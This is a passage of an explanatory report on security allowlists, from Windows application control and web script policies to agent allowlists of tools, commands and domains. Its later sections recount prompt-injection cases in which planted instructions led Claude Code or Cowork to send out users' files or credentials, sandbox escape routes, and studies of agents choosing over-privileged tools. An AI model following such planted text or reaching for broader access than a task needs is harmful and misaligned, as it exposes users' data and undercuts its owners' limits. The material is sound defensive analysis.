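A hash matches only one exact version of a file, so an altered file can evade an antivirus blocklist but won't run under an allowlist. Legitimate updates change the hash too. If a firm uses 40 programs and each has one update a month, somebody has to approve 480 new versions a year and should also remove the 480 old ones. An updated program stops working if they forget to add the new version, and if they forget to remove the old one, it can still run with flaws that attackers already know about.

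A publisher rule avoids most of this work. Many software companies attach a digital signature to their files, which shows who produced a file and that nobody has altered it since. The firm could write 25 rules, one for each company, and leave them alone for years. But each rule also permits everything else the company has signed, including programs the firm doesn't want and old versions with known flaws. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes a rule with a minimum version number, which blocks the old versions as long as someone keeps the number up to date.

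The same page shows how the rules work together, using the example of an administrator with many similar servers. The administrator installs all their usual software on one reference machine and generates publisher rules from it. One program, written inside the company, has no signature, so it gets a hash rule. The administrator then runs the policy in audit mode, which logs what the policy would have blocked without blocking it, and adds whatever is missing before enforcing the policy. Updates from the same suppliers need no further edits to the policy, but the internal program needs one on the rare occasions when it changes.

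Path rules take the least upkeep, but anybody who can save a file in an approved folder can add a program to the allowlist. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing application control* (2011, last updated November 2023) accepts path rules only if permissions stop unauthorized people from changing the folder. Its sample rules for AppLocker, an older Windows tool, approve the two main folders for Windows and installed programs. Within those folders, the rules include a short blocklist of five subfolders for ordinary programs and 11 for scripts, presumably because ordinary users can write to them.

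The agency rejects rules that rely on file names or anything else that is easy to change. The premise about recognition holds well for hashes and signatures but fails for a file name alone, because someone can give a different program the same name.

### Keeping the list current

Sedgewick and colleagues describe two ways to create an initial allowlist. An organization can use a vendor's data on known programs, or it can scan a computer that nobody has used yet. Scanning a computer already in use could approve malware that is already on it. An office manager who drafts an agent's allowlist by watching it for a month runs the same risk, since the agent may have done something harmful during that month.

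After an update, a program may look like an unknown one and stop running. Most products therefore let administrators name trusted updaters, and any file that these install or change joins the allowlist automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Windows Defender application control* describes a similar arrangement as a way to reduce the work of managing the list. It does, but nobody examines the new entries. The list then permits whatever the updater installs, so an attacker who takes over the updater can approve any file.

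Windows also has an option to approve any program with a good reputation in Microsoft's data. Sedgewick and colleagues treat such reputation services as a useful addition, while the Australian Signals Directorate says that checking a program's reputation online before it runs isn't application control. The agency's view fits the argument for allowlists better, because a good reputation is evidence that a program is harmless, but not that the organization needs it. Approving programs by reputation therefore expands the list to include much of the world's ordinary software.

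An allowlist suits a server or a public kiosk, where the needed programs are few, stable and known, better than it suits a programmer's laptop. Sedgewick and colleagues recommend allowlists most strongly for high-risk machines, and find them more practical where a central team manages the computers and the same programs run every day. They consider them generally infeasible for small and home offices, which have no central management, and warn larger organizations that they will need dedicated staff. In the university lab from the CloudAV study, students kept compiling new programs, so a strict allowlist would have stopped the coursework.

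There is less evidence about how much harm application control prevents. The Australian Signals Directorate calls it one of the most effective ways to protect a system but gives no figure. Sedgewick and colleagues write that it can stop most malware when properly configured, but this is also a judgment rather than a measurement. The claim is plausible because a new malicious file matches nothing on the allowlist. Still, Microsoft and the Australian agency advise organizations to keep their antivirus software.

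### Trusted programs that have to be blocked again

Attackers don't always need to bring in a new program, because they can misuse one already on the computer and on the allowlist. Security engineers call this living off the land. The programs most open to misuse are those designed to run or load other code, such as script interpreters, debuggers and tools for building software. These programs pass the operating system's check because they are genuine. The harm comes from the code an attacker gives them, much as Cohen's compiler does harm only with the wrong input.

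Microsoft publishes a list of such programs and recommends blocking them. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Microsoft recommended block rules* (2019) urged organizations to test these rules and apply them to programs they don't use. BornCity's *Windows Defender Application Control* (2022) reproduces the May 2022 version of the list, which had 41 entries. Windows processes deny rules before allow rules, so an organization can approve everything Microsoft has signed and still block these programs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Application control* requires the list at the top two of its three maturity levels, which grade how thoroughly an organization has protected itself.

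A blocklist inside an allowlist is much easier to maintain than the blocklists Ranum complained about, because it has to cover only the dangerous programs among those the organization already trusts. There were 41 entries, compared with the millions of malicious files a vendor has to deal with. The entries also last longer. A malware author can change a file to get past an ordinary blocklist, but changing a trusted program breaks its signature, and the outer allowlist then blocks it.

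*Copy-Paste Pitfalls* (2025), by the security company Varonis, gives an example of this protection. Varonis found a mistyped number in Microsoft's published rules that left some possible version numbers uncovered. An attacker could have exploited the gap only with an altered copy of a blocked program. If an organization allowed only signed programs, as Microsoft intended, that copy still wouldn't have run. Microsoft corrected the number after Varonis reported it.

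The inner list still has two weaknesses of other blocklists. First, Microsoft compiled it with help from outside researchers and adds programs as people discover how to misuse them, so it omits any trusted program that only an attacker knows how to misuse. Second, some organizations need the listed programs. A company that writes software, for example, can hardly block its own build tools. Microsoft tells administrators to block the listed programs unless they are specifically required, and MITRE's *Execution Prevention* (2019), a catalog of defenses by a US nonprofit, repeatedly uses the phrase "not required". Smart App Control, the consumer version described in Microsoft's *Application Control for Windows*, omits four of the recommended blocks for compatibility.

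Microsoft offers a compromise for PowerShell, one of its interpreters. The program stays on the allowlist but runs in a restricted mode, without the parts of the language that are most open to abuse. This mode rules out many harmful uses, so the organization no longer has to assume that every use of the program is harmless. But someone has to design such a mode for each program, which is much more work than adding its name to a list.

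### Lists of script sources

Most web pages contain scripts, which are small programs that the visitor's browser runs. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets their own script into somebody else's page, for example by posting it as a comment on a site that doesn't check comments properly. The browser then runs it as if the site's developers had written it, so the script may be able to read the visitor's messages or make a payment in their name.

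Content Security Policy is a second barrier if such a mistake happens. The site sends the browser a policy that lists, among other things, which hosts (named servers) scripts may come from, and the browser blocks scripts from anywhere else. A listed host might be a server that distributes popular code libraries.

Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*, tested how well this worked. They searched Google's index of about 100 billion pages and found policies on 1,680,867 hosts. Many hosts used the same policy, so only 26,011 policies were distinct. The team then checked these for settings that switch off the protection, and for listed hosts through which an attacker could run a script of their choice.

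An attacker could bypass 94.72% of the policies, most often because the policy allowed scripts from any host or allowed inline scripts, which are written directly into the page. At least one of these faults appeared in 90.63% of the policies. An attacker's script is usually inline, so a policy that allows inline scripts offers no protection against it. In addition, 75.81% of the policies listed at least one host that an attacker could exploit, but at least seven in eight of those also had one of the broader faults, so an attacker didn't need the unsafe host.

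The best test of the allowlist idea is therefore the remaining 9.37% of policies, whose owners had avoided those faults. An attacker could still bypass at least 51.05% of them, because they contained subtler mistakes or allowed unsafe hosts. To use such a bypass, an attacker would first need a mistake in the site that let them insert something into the page, so the figure doesn't mean that attackers had broken into half of these sites.

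The paper traces the unsafe hosts to the design's assumption that a listed host serves only safe content. Of the 15 hosts that sites listed most often for scripts, 14 broke this assumption. Some returned scripts containing text that the requester chose. Others served a well-known library that treats parts of the page as instructions, including parts that an attacker may have inserted. The owners of these hosts weren't malicious, and the features were useful to other customers. But a site that listed a host for one file had in effect approved every other file on it. Trusted Windows programs caused the same failure, and lists of web domains for AI agents depend on the same assumption.

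Long allowlists are especially vulnerable to this problem because one bad entry is enough to make a list fail. If each entry independently has a 2% chance of some harmful use, a list of 10 entries has an 82% chance of containing none, while a list of 50 has a 36% chance. With hosts as unsafe as the popular ones in the study, even a short list is likely to fail. However, the owner of an allowlist can at least examine every entry, while nobody can examine the harmful items missing from a blocklist. Google released a free tool that checks the entries in script policies.

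### Sites that gave up

Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, used the Internet Archive to follow the policies of 10,000 popular sites from 2012 to 2018. Of 449 sites that tested a content restriction policy in a mode that only reports violations, 251 (56%) never enforced one. Others kept correcting their lists for months and then gave up. A site may load advertising, maps and visitor statistics from other companies, which change their scripts and hosts without asking the site's owner. The set of sources the site needs may be fairly small, but the owner doesn't fully know or control it.

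They also found that more than 13% of the sites that tried to control scripts listed domains that had expired, contained obvious typos or pointed to private network addresses. Anybody can register an expired domain and serve scripts that the policy permits, so an attacker could get onto an allowlist this way, much as phishers get around blocklists by registering new domains. The recognition premise fails in this case even though the browser matches the name correctly, because the name no longer belongs to the people the site meant to trust.

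By the end of the period, content restriction was no longer the main use of these policies. Of the 1,233 sites that had enforced one, 720 (58%) used it for other purposes, such as requiring encrypted connections. Rules for these other purposes are a line or two long and don't require the site owner to know which scripts a page runs.

### Marking the script instead of its source

Weichselbaum and colleagues concluded that nobody can maintain a safe list of hosts for a complex site, and proposed using one-time tokens instead. The method works like this:

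1. Each time somebody requests a page, the server creates a new random token.
2. It puts the token in the policy and on every script that the site's developers placed in the page.
3. The browser runs only scripts whose token matches the one in the policy.

An attacker can still insert a script into the page, but can't guess the token, so the browser ignores the script.

Listing a host approves every script there, for any page and any purpose, and an attacker can refer to a listed host as easily as the developers can. The token approves a single script, on the grounds that a developer put that script in the page. The equivalent for a firm that pays invoices would be to replace its list of approved suppliers with a random approval number for each order. A fraudster could identify a supplier and imitate it, but couldn't produce a valid number for an order that nobody placed.

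Tokens also remove most of the upkeep. Janc, Spagnuolo and colleagues (2016), in *Reshaping web defenses with strict Content Security Policy*, call building a safe host list for a complex site "often all but impossible." Their alternative uses a setting called strict-dynamic, which makes the browser trust any further scripts loaded by a script with a valid token. The policy stays the same when the site changes. But as with trusted updaters, nobody approves the additional scripts individually, so if an approved script can be tricked into loading something harmful, the browser will run it.

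The server must also create a new token each time it sends the page. If it sends the same stored copy to many visitors, an attacker can read the token in one copy and use it to attack another visitor. A token also doesn't limit what an approved script does once it runs.

Google adopted the method for many of its own services. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* says that cross-site scripting accounted for 30% of Google's payments to outside researchers for reporting security flaws in 2018, and 4.1% in 2023. All the remaining reports concerned services that hadn't yet moved to Trusted Types, an additional part of Content Security Policy that stops a page from treating unchecked text as code. The 2018 figure is uncertain, since Weichselbaum's *Modern security features for web apps* puts it at 35.6%. The share could also fall because Google pays more for other flaws. Report URI has a commercial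 interest in these policies, since it sells tools for managing them. The services it praises used Trusted Types as well as tokens, so the drop can't be attributed to tokens alone. But a drop this large is hard to explain unless the new policies caused much of it.

### Ten years after the proposal

Site owners have been slow to adopt these policies. HTTP Archive's *Security*, part of a yearly survey of the web, found Content Security Policy on 21.9% of sites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among sites whose policy restricted scripts, about 20% used tokens and 10% used strict-dynamic, while 92% had the setting that allows inline scripts. The 92% figure overstates the problem, because modern browsers ignore the setting when the policy also contains a token, and developers keep it for older browsers. Subtracting the 20% with tokens shows that at least about 72% of these policies have the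 setting but no token. Some of those are safe too, because listing the hashes of approved inline scripts has the same effect as a token.

Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* counted 170,057 policies across 819,002 popular sites on June 13, 2026, up from roughly 1,400 in 2016. Of the 2026 policies, 46.8% used the inline setting, 24.7% used tokens and 1.6% used strict-dynamic. These shares include policies that don't deal with scripts, so they can't be compared directly with HTTP Archive's. Either way, at most about a quarter of policies use the replacement for host lists.

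Report URI explains that owners would have to find every inline script on every page before they could safely forbid the unapproved ones, and a wrong guess breaks the site. Keeping the setting is therefore reasonable for each owner, although it removes most of the benefit of having a policy. Someone who adds a broad entry to an office agent's allowlist to stop complaints is making much the same choice.

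Of the four premises, recognition has held up best, provided that the list identifies an exact file, a signature or a marked script rather than a location. The needed items are few, stable and known on some computers, but not on most large websites. A list stays narrow only if somebody has the time and authority to keep it that way. The premise that a listed item is harmless however anybody uses it failed in both systems. Choosing entries more carefully can't fully fix this, because some of the most dangerous items, such as an office agent's payment tool, are also ones people need.

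## Allowlists of tools, commands and domains for agents

An agent's allowlist can name tools, shell commands, web domains, or the files and network connections that the agent's programs may reach. Each kind of list restricts something different, so each leaves different gaps.

| An entry names | What the gate checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A tool | The name of the tool the model calls | Every use of that tool, such as a payment to the wrong account |
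| A shell command | The text of the command | Whatever the program does once it runs |
| A web domain | The name of the server | Every page, account and service there |
| A file or network connection | What a running program tries to open | Any harm within the permitted folders and connections |

Suppose a company's office agent emails the salary table to the whole staff. An allowlist of tools permits this because sending messages is part of the agent's job, and an allowlist of domains permits it because the message goes through the company's own mail provider. An allowlist of shell commands doesn't apply, because the agent never used the shell.

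### A list in the prompt and a list outside it

A firm can list the permitted tools in the agent's instructions or have a gate enforce the list. Uppala (2026) compared the two approaches in *Prompts Don't Protect*, using 507 tools modeled on real services such as payments, messaging and customer records.

Each of 200 tasks was designed to lead an agent outside its field. In one, somebody claiming to be the chief financial officer orders an analytics agent to override the access controls and refund $5,000. A quarter of the tasks relied on claimed authority like this, and the others named the forbidden operation, hinted at it or led up to it with an innocent request. The model was shown between 71 and 182 tools and had to pick one.

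Uppala ran the tasks with no guidance, then with a prompt that named every permitted tool and forbade the rest. In a third version, a gate showed the model only the tools in its own field and checked each call again before passing it on. The table gives the share of tasks in which the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No list | List in the prompt | List enforced by a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
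| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, since a gate that blocks every unlisted call scores zero with any model. The experiment's real finding, shown in the middle column, is that the prompt helped two of the models a great deal and Qwen only a little.

These rates probably overstate how often an agent would break the rule in practice, because the model had to pick a tool and couldn't decline. In a further test, Uppala let the models decline 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy. With the list only in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 called no tool for 99 of them, while Llama called none for only 13. Some of Llama's other calls may have been to permitted tools that couldn't do the task. But Haiku may have called few tools whatever the request, since it exactly completed only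 19.3% of 140 legitimate requests under the same conditions.

All three models are small, and larger ones may obey a list in the prompt more reliably. But the case for a gate doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a list in the prompt works only if the model follows it, and an attacker will try to persuade the model not to. Uppala also estimates that naming 500 tools in the prompt would add about 25,000 tokens, or word fragments, to every request, whereas the gate added a median delay of 1.5 milliseconds.

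Compared with the prompt, the gate that hides forbidden tools raised Llama's success rate on legitimate work from 77.9% to 82.1% but lowered Qwen's from 60.7% to 48.6%, although it refused none of the permitted calls. The gate admits tools by field, so a payments agent can use every payments tool in the collection. Limiting what the agent does with those tools requires rules about the arguments it passes to them.

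### When a broader tool is also on the list

A gate that enforces its list perfectly can still permit more than a task needs. For example, a firm may have approved both a tool that only reads the calendar and one that also opens email and files. An agent that has to look up a meeting could then use either.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) studied which tools AI agents choose. The team wrote 544 scenarios, each with three narrow tools and three broader ones. Two language models, then human reviewers, checked that every tool could do the job alone. The team made calls to the narrow tools fail with temporary faults, such as a lost connection, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a broad tool before trying all three narrow ones.

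Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios, and Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%. Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, about 2.6%, calculated from its rates for the study's five kinds of risk. GPT-5.2 used a broad tool too soon in 53 scenarios. It started with the broad tool in only five of these, switched to it after trying one narrow tool in 13, and switched after trying two in 35. An owner who watched this agent on an ordinary day might conclude that it neither needed nor used the broad tools.

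A tool that opens the whole mailbox is just as dangerous when the calendar is down, but many users would apply a looser standard than the one used in the count. After two lost connections, an agent might reasonably expect the third narrow tool to fail too, and its user might prefer a finished task to another attempt.

Training agents to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce their use of over-privileged tools. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behavior from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Another model's rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because looking up a meeting isn't harmful and the agent has no reason to refuse. Telling agents in the prompt to prefer narrow tools helped, but less after those tools had failed. Training that directly targeted over-privileged choices worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's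 rate to 27.0%.

An owner can get a more dependable result by leaving the broad tools off the list, or by requiring a person's approval before the agent uses one. The agent then has to stop or wait when all the narrow tools fail. This is a minor drawback if failures are rare, but a serious one if the agent works overnight with nobody available to approve.

### Commands that start other programs

With shell commands, even a short allowlist of familiar names can permit almost anything. Let *E*(*g*) be the set of effects that a permitted command *g* can have, whatever its arguments. The allowlist as a whole permits every effect in any of these sets:

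*E*(*G*) = *E*(*g*₁) ∪ *E*(*g*₂) ∪ … ∪ *E*(*g*ₙ)

For a command that displays the date, the set *E*(*g*) is tiny. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so its set contains nearly everything the user's account can do. Adding one interpreter to a list of 30 harmless commands therefore makes the list permit nearly everything. Adding a build tool or test runner has the same effect, because these tools follow instructions in the project's files, and the coding agent's job is to edit those files.

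Some programs with this power don't look like interpreters. Users who added a Claude Code rule allowing a common file-search program probably meant to allow only searches. Until April 2026, the rule also allowed the program's options for deleting files and starting other programs, according to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026).

Vendors make the same mistake in the lists they ship. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in a public database of security flaws, describes an early version of Claude Code's built-in list of safe commands as too broad. The list let an agent read a file and send its contents over the network without prompting the user. To exploit this reliably, an attacker had to plant instructions in something the agent read. The flaw affected all versions before 1.0.4, in which Anthropic fixed it. RyotaK later found eight bypasses (CVE-2025-66032) that relied on gaps in blocklists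 of arguments rather than on an overly broad allowlist.

### Domains with more than one owner

Approving a web domain for an agent assumes that everything on that host is safe, an assumption that failed for script policies. If the site publishes files uploaded by its users, approving the domain allows files from anyone with an account.

Fetching a web page also sends a request to the server, and anyone who can observe that request there may learn from it. An agent that has read a confidential file can therefore leak information through a tool that is only supposed to read the web.

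Claude Code's web fetch tool has a list of trusted domains that it can visit without asking, and two of the official advisories concern this list. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) describes a flaw in how the program matched addresses to the list. The listed domains were sound, but the program checked only whether an address began with a trusted name, so an attacker could register a different domain that began the same way. This broke the premise that a program can recognize what is on its list, which held up best for programs with digital signatures. The flaw affected all versions before 1.0.111, in which Anthropic fixed it.

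The other case needed no imitation because Anthropic had put the whole domain of Hugging Face, a site where anybody can publish AI models and data, on the list. Claude Code therefore fetched pages from strangers' repositories as readily as the company's own documentation. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that an attacker who had planted instructions could use such requests to extract files or other data that the agent could read. The pre-approval also overrode the user's own restrictions on tools, so even users with a short allowlist were exposed. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 onward and was fixed in 2.1.163.

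*Claude Code v2.1.162 to v2.1.165 Major Updates* (2026), by the Japanese IT company Classmethod, lists a related fix in the previous version, 2.1.162. From then on, users' permission rules also applied to pre-approved domains, so users could at least overrule the vendor's entries.

A domain can be unsafe to allow even if its owner publishes everything on it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own servers, which also store files for other customers. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the upload passed the allowlist check because its destination was on the list.

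Anthropic couldn't remove the entry, because the product depends on its servers. Instead, it added a program that forwards only requests that carry the credential issued for that session. The one-time tokens that replaced host lists in script policies work on the same principle, since both check who a request belongs to instead of where it is going. But each service needs its own check, and the owner of a domain list usually can't add one to other people's websites.

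### How long the gaps stood

Release dates give a rough measure of how long each of the three flaws in Claude Code lasted.

| Flaw | Present by | Repaired | Days between | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overbroad list of safe commands | April 2, 2025 | May 28, 2025 | 56 | August 18, 2025 |
| Loose matching of trusted domains | April 2, 2025 | September 10, 2025 | 161 | February 3, 2026 |
| Pre-approved hosting site | April 2, 2025 | June 4, 2026 | 428 | June 17, 2026 |

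The starting dates are the same because Anthropic gives April 2, 2025 as the date of every version from 0.2.21 to 0.2.61. Some of these versions probably came out earlier, so the true intervals may be longer. The starting date for the loose matching is the least certain. GitLab lists all earlier versions as affected, but the oldest had no web fetch tool. The tool first appeared in version 0.2.53, and the hosting site was pre-approved by 0.2.54, so the list of trusted domains probably dates from around then.

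These intervals don't measure detection lag or time to first abuse. The advisories contain no reports of attacks. An attacker may have found one of the gaps within a week, or the people who reported the gaps may have been the first to find them.

The intervals fit the earlier point that a wrong allowlist entry is hard to notice because it doesn't block anyone's work. One of these gaps lasted 14 months in a product that developers used every day.

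Anthropic could distribute repairs easily once it knew about the flaws, because Claude Code normally updates itself. It published each advisory after releasing the repaired version, 13 days later in one case and almost five months later in another. The release notes for versions 1.0.4 and 1.0.111 don't mention the security fixes, perhaps to avoid alerting attackers before everyone had updated. If a firm had written an equally broad entry in its own settings, no outside researchers would have been looking for it and no automatic update would have repaired it.

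### Limits that the operating system enforces

A sandbox can serve as an allowlist of effects. The owner lists the folders that programs may change and the servers they may contact, and the operating system blocks all other changes and connections while the programs run. Anthropic describes this approach as supervising what the agent is able to do rather than what it does.

Enforcing rules in the operating system removes the main weakness of command lists. The Debian commands that Chen and Lin found could display a file all have to ask the operating system to open it, so one rule there covers them all, as well as commands that nobody has thought of. The rule also covers programs that a command starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. An interpreter is much less dangerous in a sandbox because *E*(*g*) shrinks to what the sandbox permits.

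Anthropic released a sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands in October 2025. By default, commands in the sandbox can change files only in the project folder and a temporary folder, and the user has to approve each new domain a command tries to reach. Read access works more like a blocklist, since commands can read files elsewhere on the computer unless the user adds a rule against it.

The sandbox reduces permission prompts because commands that can't do much harm no longer need the user's approval. According to InfoQ, Anthropic reports an 84% reduction. This figure doesn't measure how many harmful actions the sandbox stops.

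The current documentation from Anthropic also describes a good deal that the sandbox doesn't cover:

- It is off until the user turns it on, and it isn't available for commands on ordinary Windows.
- It applies only to shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do outside services that the user has connected. A rule that stops shell commands from reading a file of passwords doesn't stop the file-reading tool, so the user needs a second rule for that.
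- If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because some software is missing, Claude Code runs the commands without it unless the user has chosen a stricter setting. Wagner's crashed firewall forwards nothing, but here a failure removes the protection.
- When a command fails in the sandbox, the agent may try it again outside. The user normally has to approve this, but a rule that already allows the command approves the retry too.

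The last of these raises the problem of interpreters again. An owner may have allowed a build tool long ago to avoid prompts. If that tool now fails in the sandbox, the agent can run it outside with the user's full access and no prompt. Anthropic similarly warns that if users exempt an interpreter or a script in the project folder from the sandbox, the agent can write a file and then run it without any of the sandbox's limits. Users can turn off retries outside the sandbox, and narrow exemptions limit what the agent can run there.

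Settings stored with a project can also bypass the limits, because whoever supplies the project also supplies its settings. Claude Code used to read some of these settings before the user had decided whether to trust the folder. Outsiders reported one case in which a project's settings could start a program at launch. Claude Code now waits for the user's decision, and a project's settings can't turn off the sandbox's file protection.

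Anthropic is still extending the limits and repairing the older checks. In October 2026, it added an option that stops the agent's file-editing tools from changing anything outside the working folders. Ten days later, it corrected the checks on copying and moving files, which had treated the same command differently when the agent wrote out the command's full path. The operating system's limits avoid this problem because they don't depend on how the agent writes a command.

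For Cowork, Anthropic chose a stronger boundary because office workers are less likely than programmers to recognize a dangerous command. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that contains only the folder the user selected. The user's passwords and other files stay outside it, so no one has to write rules to stop the agent from reading them.

### What a sandbox can't judge

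A sandbox can detect which file a program is trying to change, but not whether the user wants the change. In the cleanup task from *Overeager Coding Agents*, agents deleted credentials in the folder the user had asked them to tidy. A sandbox that allowed the cleanup would also have let them delete the credentials, so a backup would have helped more.

A sandboxed program can also leave behind something harmful, such as a script in the project folder that does nothing until a developer runs it outside the sandbox the next day. The operating system permits the write and does not link it to what the developer does later.

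The network limit has to hold even when the user makes the request. InfoQ describes an exercise in which a phishing message persuaded an Anthropic employee to give Claude Code a plausible instruction to fetch cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Asking the employee to approve the new domain probably wouldn't have stopped many of these transfers, because the employee believed the request was genuine. A domain allowlist that only an administrator could change would have stopped them, unless the attacker's address was on a permitted site.

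For the office agent, most of the danger comes from its mail and payment tools, which a sandbox around shell commands doesn't cover. Even if the operating system restricted all the agent's connections, it would have to allow those to the bank's server. Payments to real suppliers and to fraudsters both go through that server, so the operating system would allow both.

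## Harm from combinations of permitted actions

The office agent needs to read private files to answer the manager's questions about salaries and contracts, and it needs to email suppliers. Both actions belong on its allowlist. But an agent that reads the salary table and then emails a supplier can paste the table into the email. A gate that checks one call at a time permits both, since the harm comes only from combining them.

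Nobody can list every harmful sequence of permitted actions. An agent with 20 permitted tools can call them in 20¹⁰ different sequences in ten steps, about ten trillion, even ignoring the arguments to each call. Reviewing one sequence per second would take more than 300,000 years, which rules out an allowlist of sequences as well as a blocklist.

A single rule can cover many sequences at once, though. Suppose one of the 20 tools reads private files, another sends outside messages, and the rule forbids any outside message after a private read. Of the 20¹⁰ possible ten-step sequences, 19¹⁰ contain no private read, and another 10 × 19⁹ contain a private read but no outside message after the first one. The rule permits these and forbids the remaining sequences, about 882 billion.

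Attackers combined permitted components to cause harm long before AI agents existed. In return-oriented programming, which Hovav Shacham described in 2007, an attacker who can't add code to a program chains together short fragments of the program's existing code.

### What a gate can enforce by watching

Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a mechanism doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done with different data. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

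1. A single run shows whether the program broke the rule.
2. Once the program has broken the rule, nothing it does later can put that right.
3. Every violation shows at some definite step.

"Never pay an invoice without an approved order" meets all three conditions. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" doesn't, because the agent could still pay an invoice later, however long it has waited. "Pay every valid invoice within 30 days" is violated at a definite moment, but a gate can't enforce it either, because blocking the agent's actions doesn't stop the deadline from passing.

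Secrecy in the strict sense fails the first condition. Suppose the agent reads the salary table and then writes to a supplier, "Yes, Thursday works." Whether this reveals anything about salaries depends on what the agent would have written if the table had been different, and the gate has data from only one run. A gate meant to prevent leaks therefore has to enforce a stricter rule that it can check, and it will block some harmless messages.

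Schneider expresses enforceable rules as automata. An automaton has a set of states, a starting state and a table that gives the next state for each possible step. If the table has no entry for a step, the gate refuses it. One of his examples, which forbids sending after a file has been read, needs only two states. For the office agent, call them *q*₀ (nothing private read yet) and *q*₁ (something private read):

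- In *q*₀, a private read leads to *q*₁, and every other step leads back to *q*₀.
- In *q*₁, an outside message has no entry, and every other step leads back to *q*₁.

In a harmless sequence, the agent confirms a delivery with a supplier (*q*₀), reads the salary table (*q*₁) and writes a summary for the manager (*q*₁). The gate allows all three actions. In an attack, the agent opens a supplier's PDF that contains a planted instruction (*q*₀), reads the salary table (*q*₁) and tries to email it to the address in the PDF. The gate blocks the email because *q*₁ has no entry for that action.

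The gate would also refuse the delivery confirmation if the agent had read the salary table first. Suppose the agent works all day in one session, tries to send 20 outside messages, and reads its first private file after the second. The gate refuses the other 18. If only one of those would have leaked private data, the firm also loses 17 legitimate messages.

Starting a new session for each job would reduce the number of legitimate messages blocked. If only five of the messages follow a private read in the same job, the gate blocks the leak and four legitimate messages. But a new session also resets the automaton to *q*₀, so an agent that copied the salaries into an ordinary file in one session could send that file in the next.

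The rule must also cover every way a program can send a message, and Schneider warns that there may be many, some of them obscure. Claude Code's web fetch tool was one, because an attacker could use its requests to carry data out. An automaton therefore removes the need to list sequences, but somebody still has to list the actions in each category.

### Whether a right can ever leak

Before switching the agent on, an owner might want to know whether any sequence of permitted actions could give someone access they shouldn't have. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976) that no program can answer this question for every system, a result much like Cohen's theorem about viruses.

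In their model, a table records which rights each user or program has to each file. A command checks the table for certain rights and, if they are there, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and files. The question is whether some sequence of commands could give a right to somebody who didn't already have it. In the office, for example, members of the accounts group may read the salary table, and the agent may add contractors to that group so that they can submit invoices. Each permission looks reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to give contractors access to the salary table.

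Rothstein (2005) explains in *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* that the proof makes such a system imitate a Turing machine, a general model of a computer. The right leaks exactly when the machine reaches a particular state, and no program can determine in every case whether it ever will.

The theorem covers arbitrary systems, and Harrison and colleagues point out that it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. They also give a method that works whenever each command makes only one change to the table, though they call such systems "not terribly realistic." If nobody can create new users or files, the table has a finite number of possible arrangements, so a program could in principle check them all.

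Despite this result, a gate can refuse the step that would leak the right when the agent attempts it, without having to predict it. A firm can also avoid most of the problem by giving the agent no tools that change permissions, because the agent then can't alter the table, however many steps it takes.

### Limits on combinations of abilities

Two proposals from 2025 restrict what an agent can combine, regardless of the order of its steps. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three abilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text where the agent will read it and get the agent to send out the private data. Willison advises people who combine tools from different sources to avoid giving an agent all three abilities.

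To apply this to 20 tools, the firm needs to make only 60 judgments, one for each pairing of tool and ability, instead of reviewing ten trillion sequences. The judgments take some care because one tool can provide all three abilities. GitHub's official connector for agents could read public issues that anybody can file, read private code and publish text. An ordinary email tool also provides all three, since it can read messages from strangers, access a private mailbox and send messages.

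The abilities can also belong to different agents that work together. Willison's *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A poisoned web page led the main agent to collect credentials, and a second agent with a browser sent them to the attacker's site. An owner therefore has to consider the combined abilities of the whole group.

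The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers actions such as payments and deletions. It recommends that, until there is a reliable way to detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

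If a job needs all three, a person should supervise the agent or approve its actions. The office agent has all three whenever it reads suppliers' emails, opens private files and sends messages. The firm could let it read only emails from trusted senders, but then it would miss invoices from new suppliers, and an attacker might break into a trusted supplier's mailbox. Without the private files, it couldn't answer the manager's questions about salaries. The most practical choice is probably to let it write freely to a short list of recipients and have a person check every other message.

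Meta also lets an agent's permissions change during a session. For example, the agent can browse the web without access to internal systems, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens them. This is a two-state automaton much like Schneider's, except that it removes the outside channel in advance.

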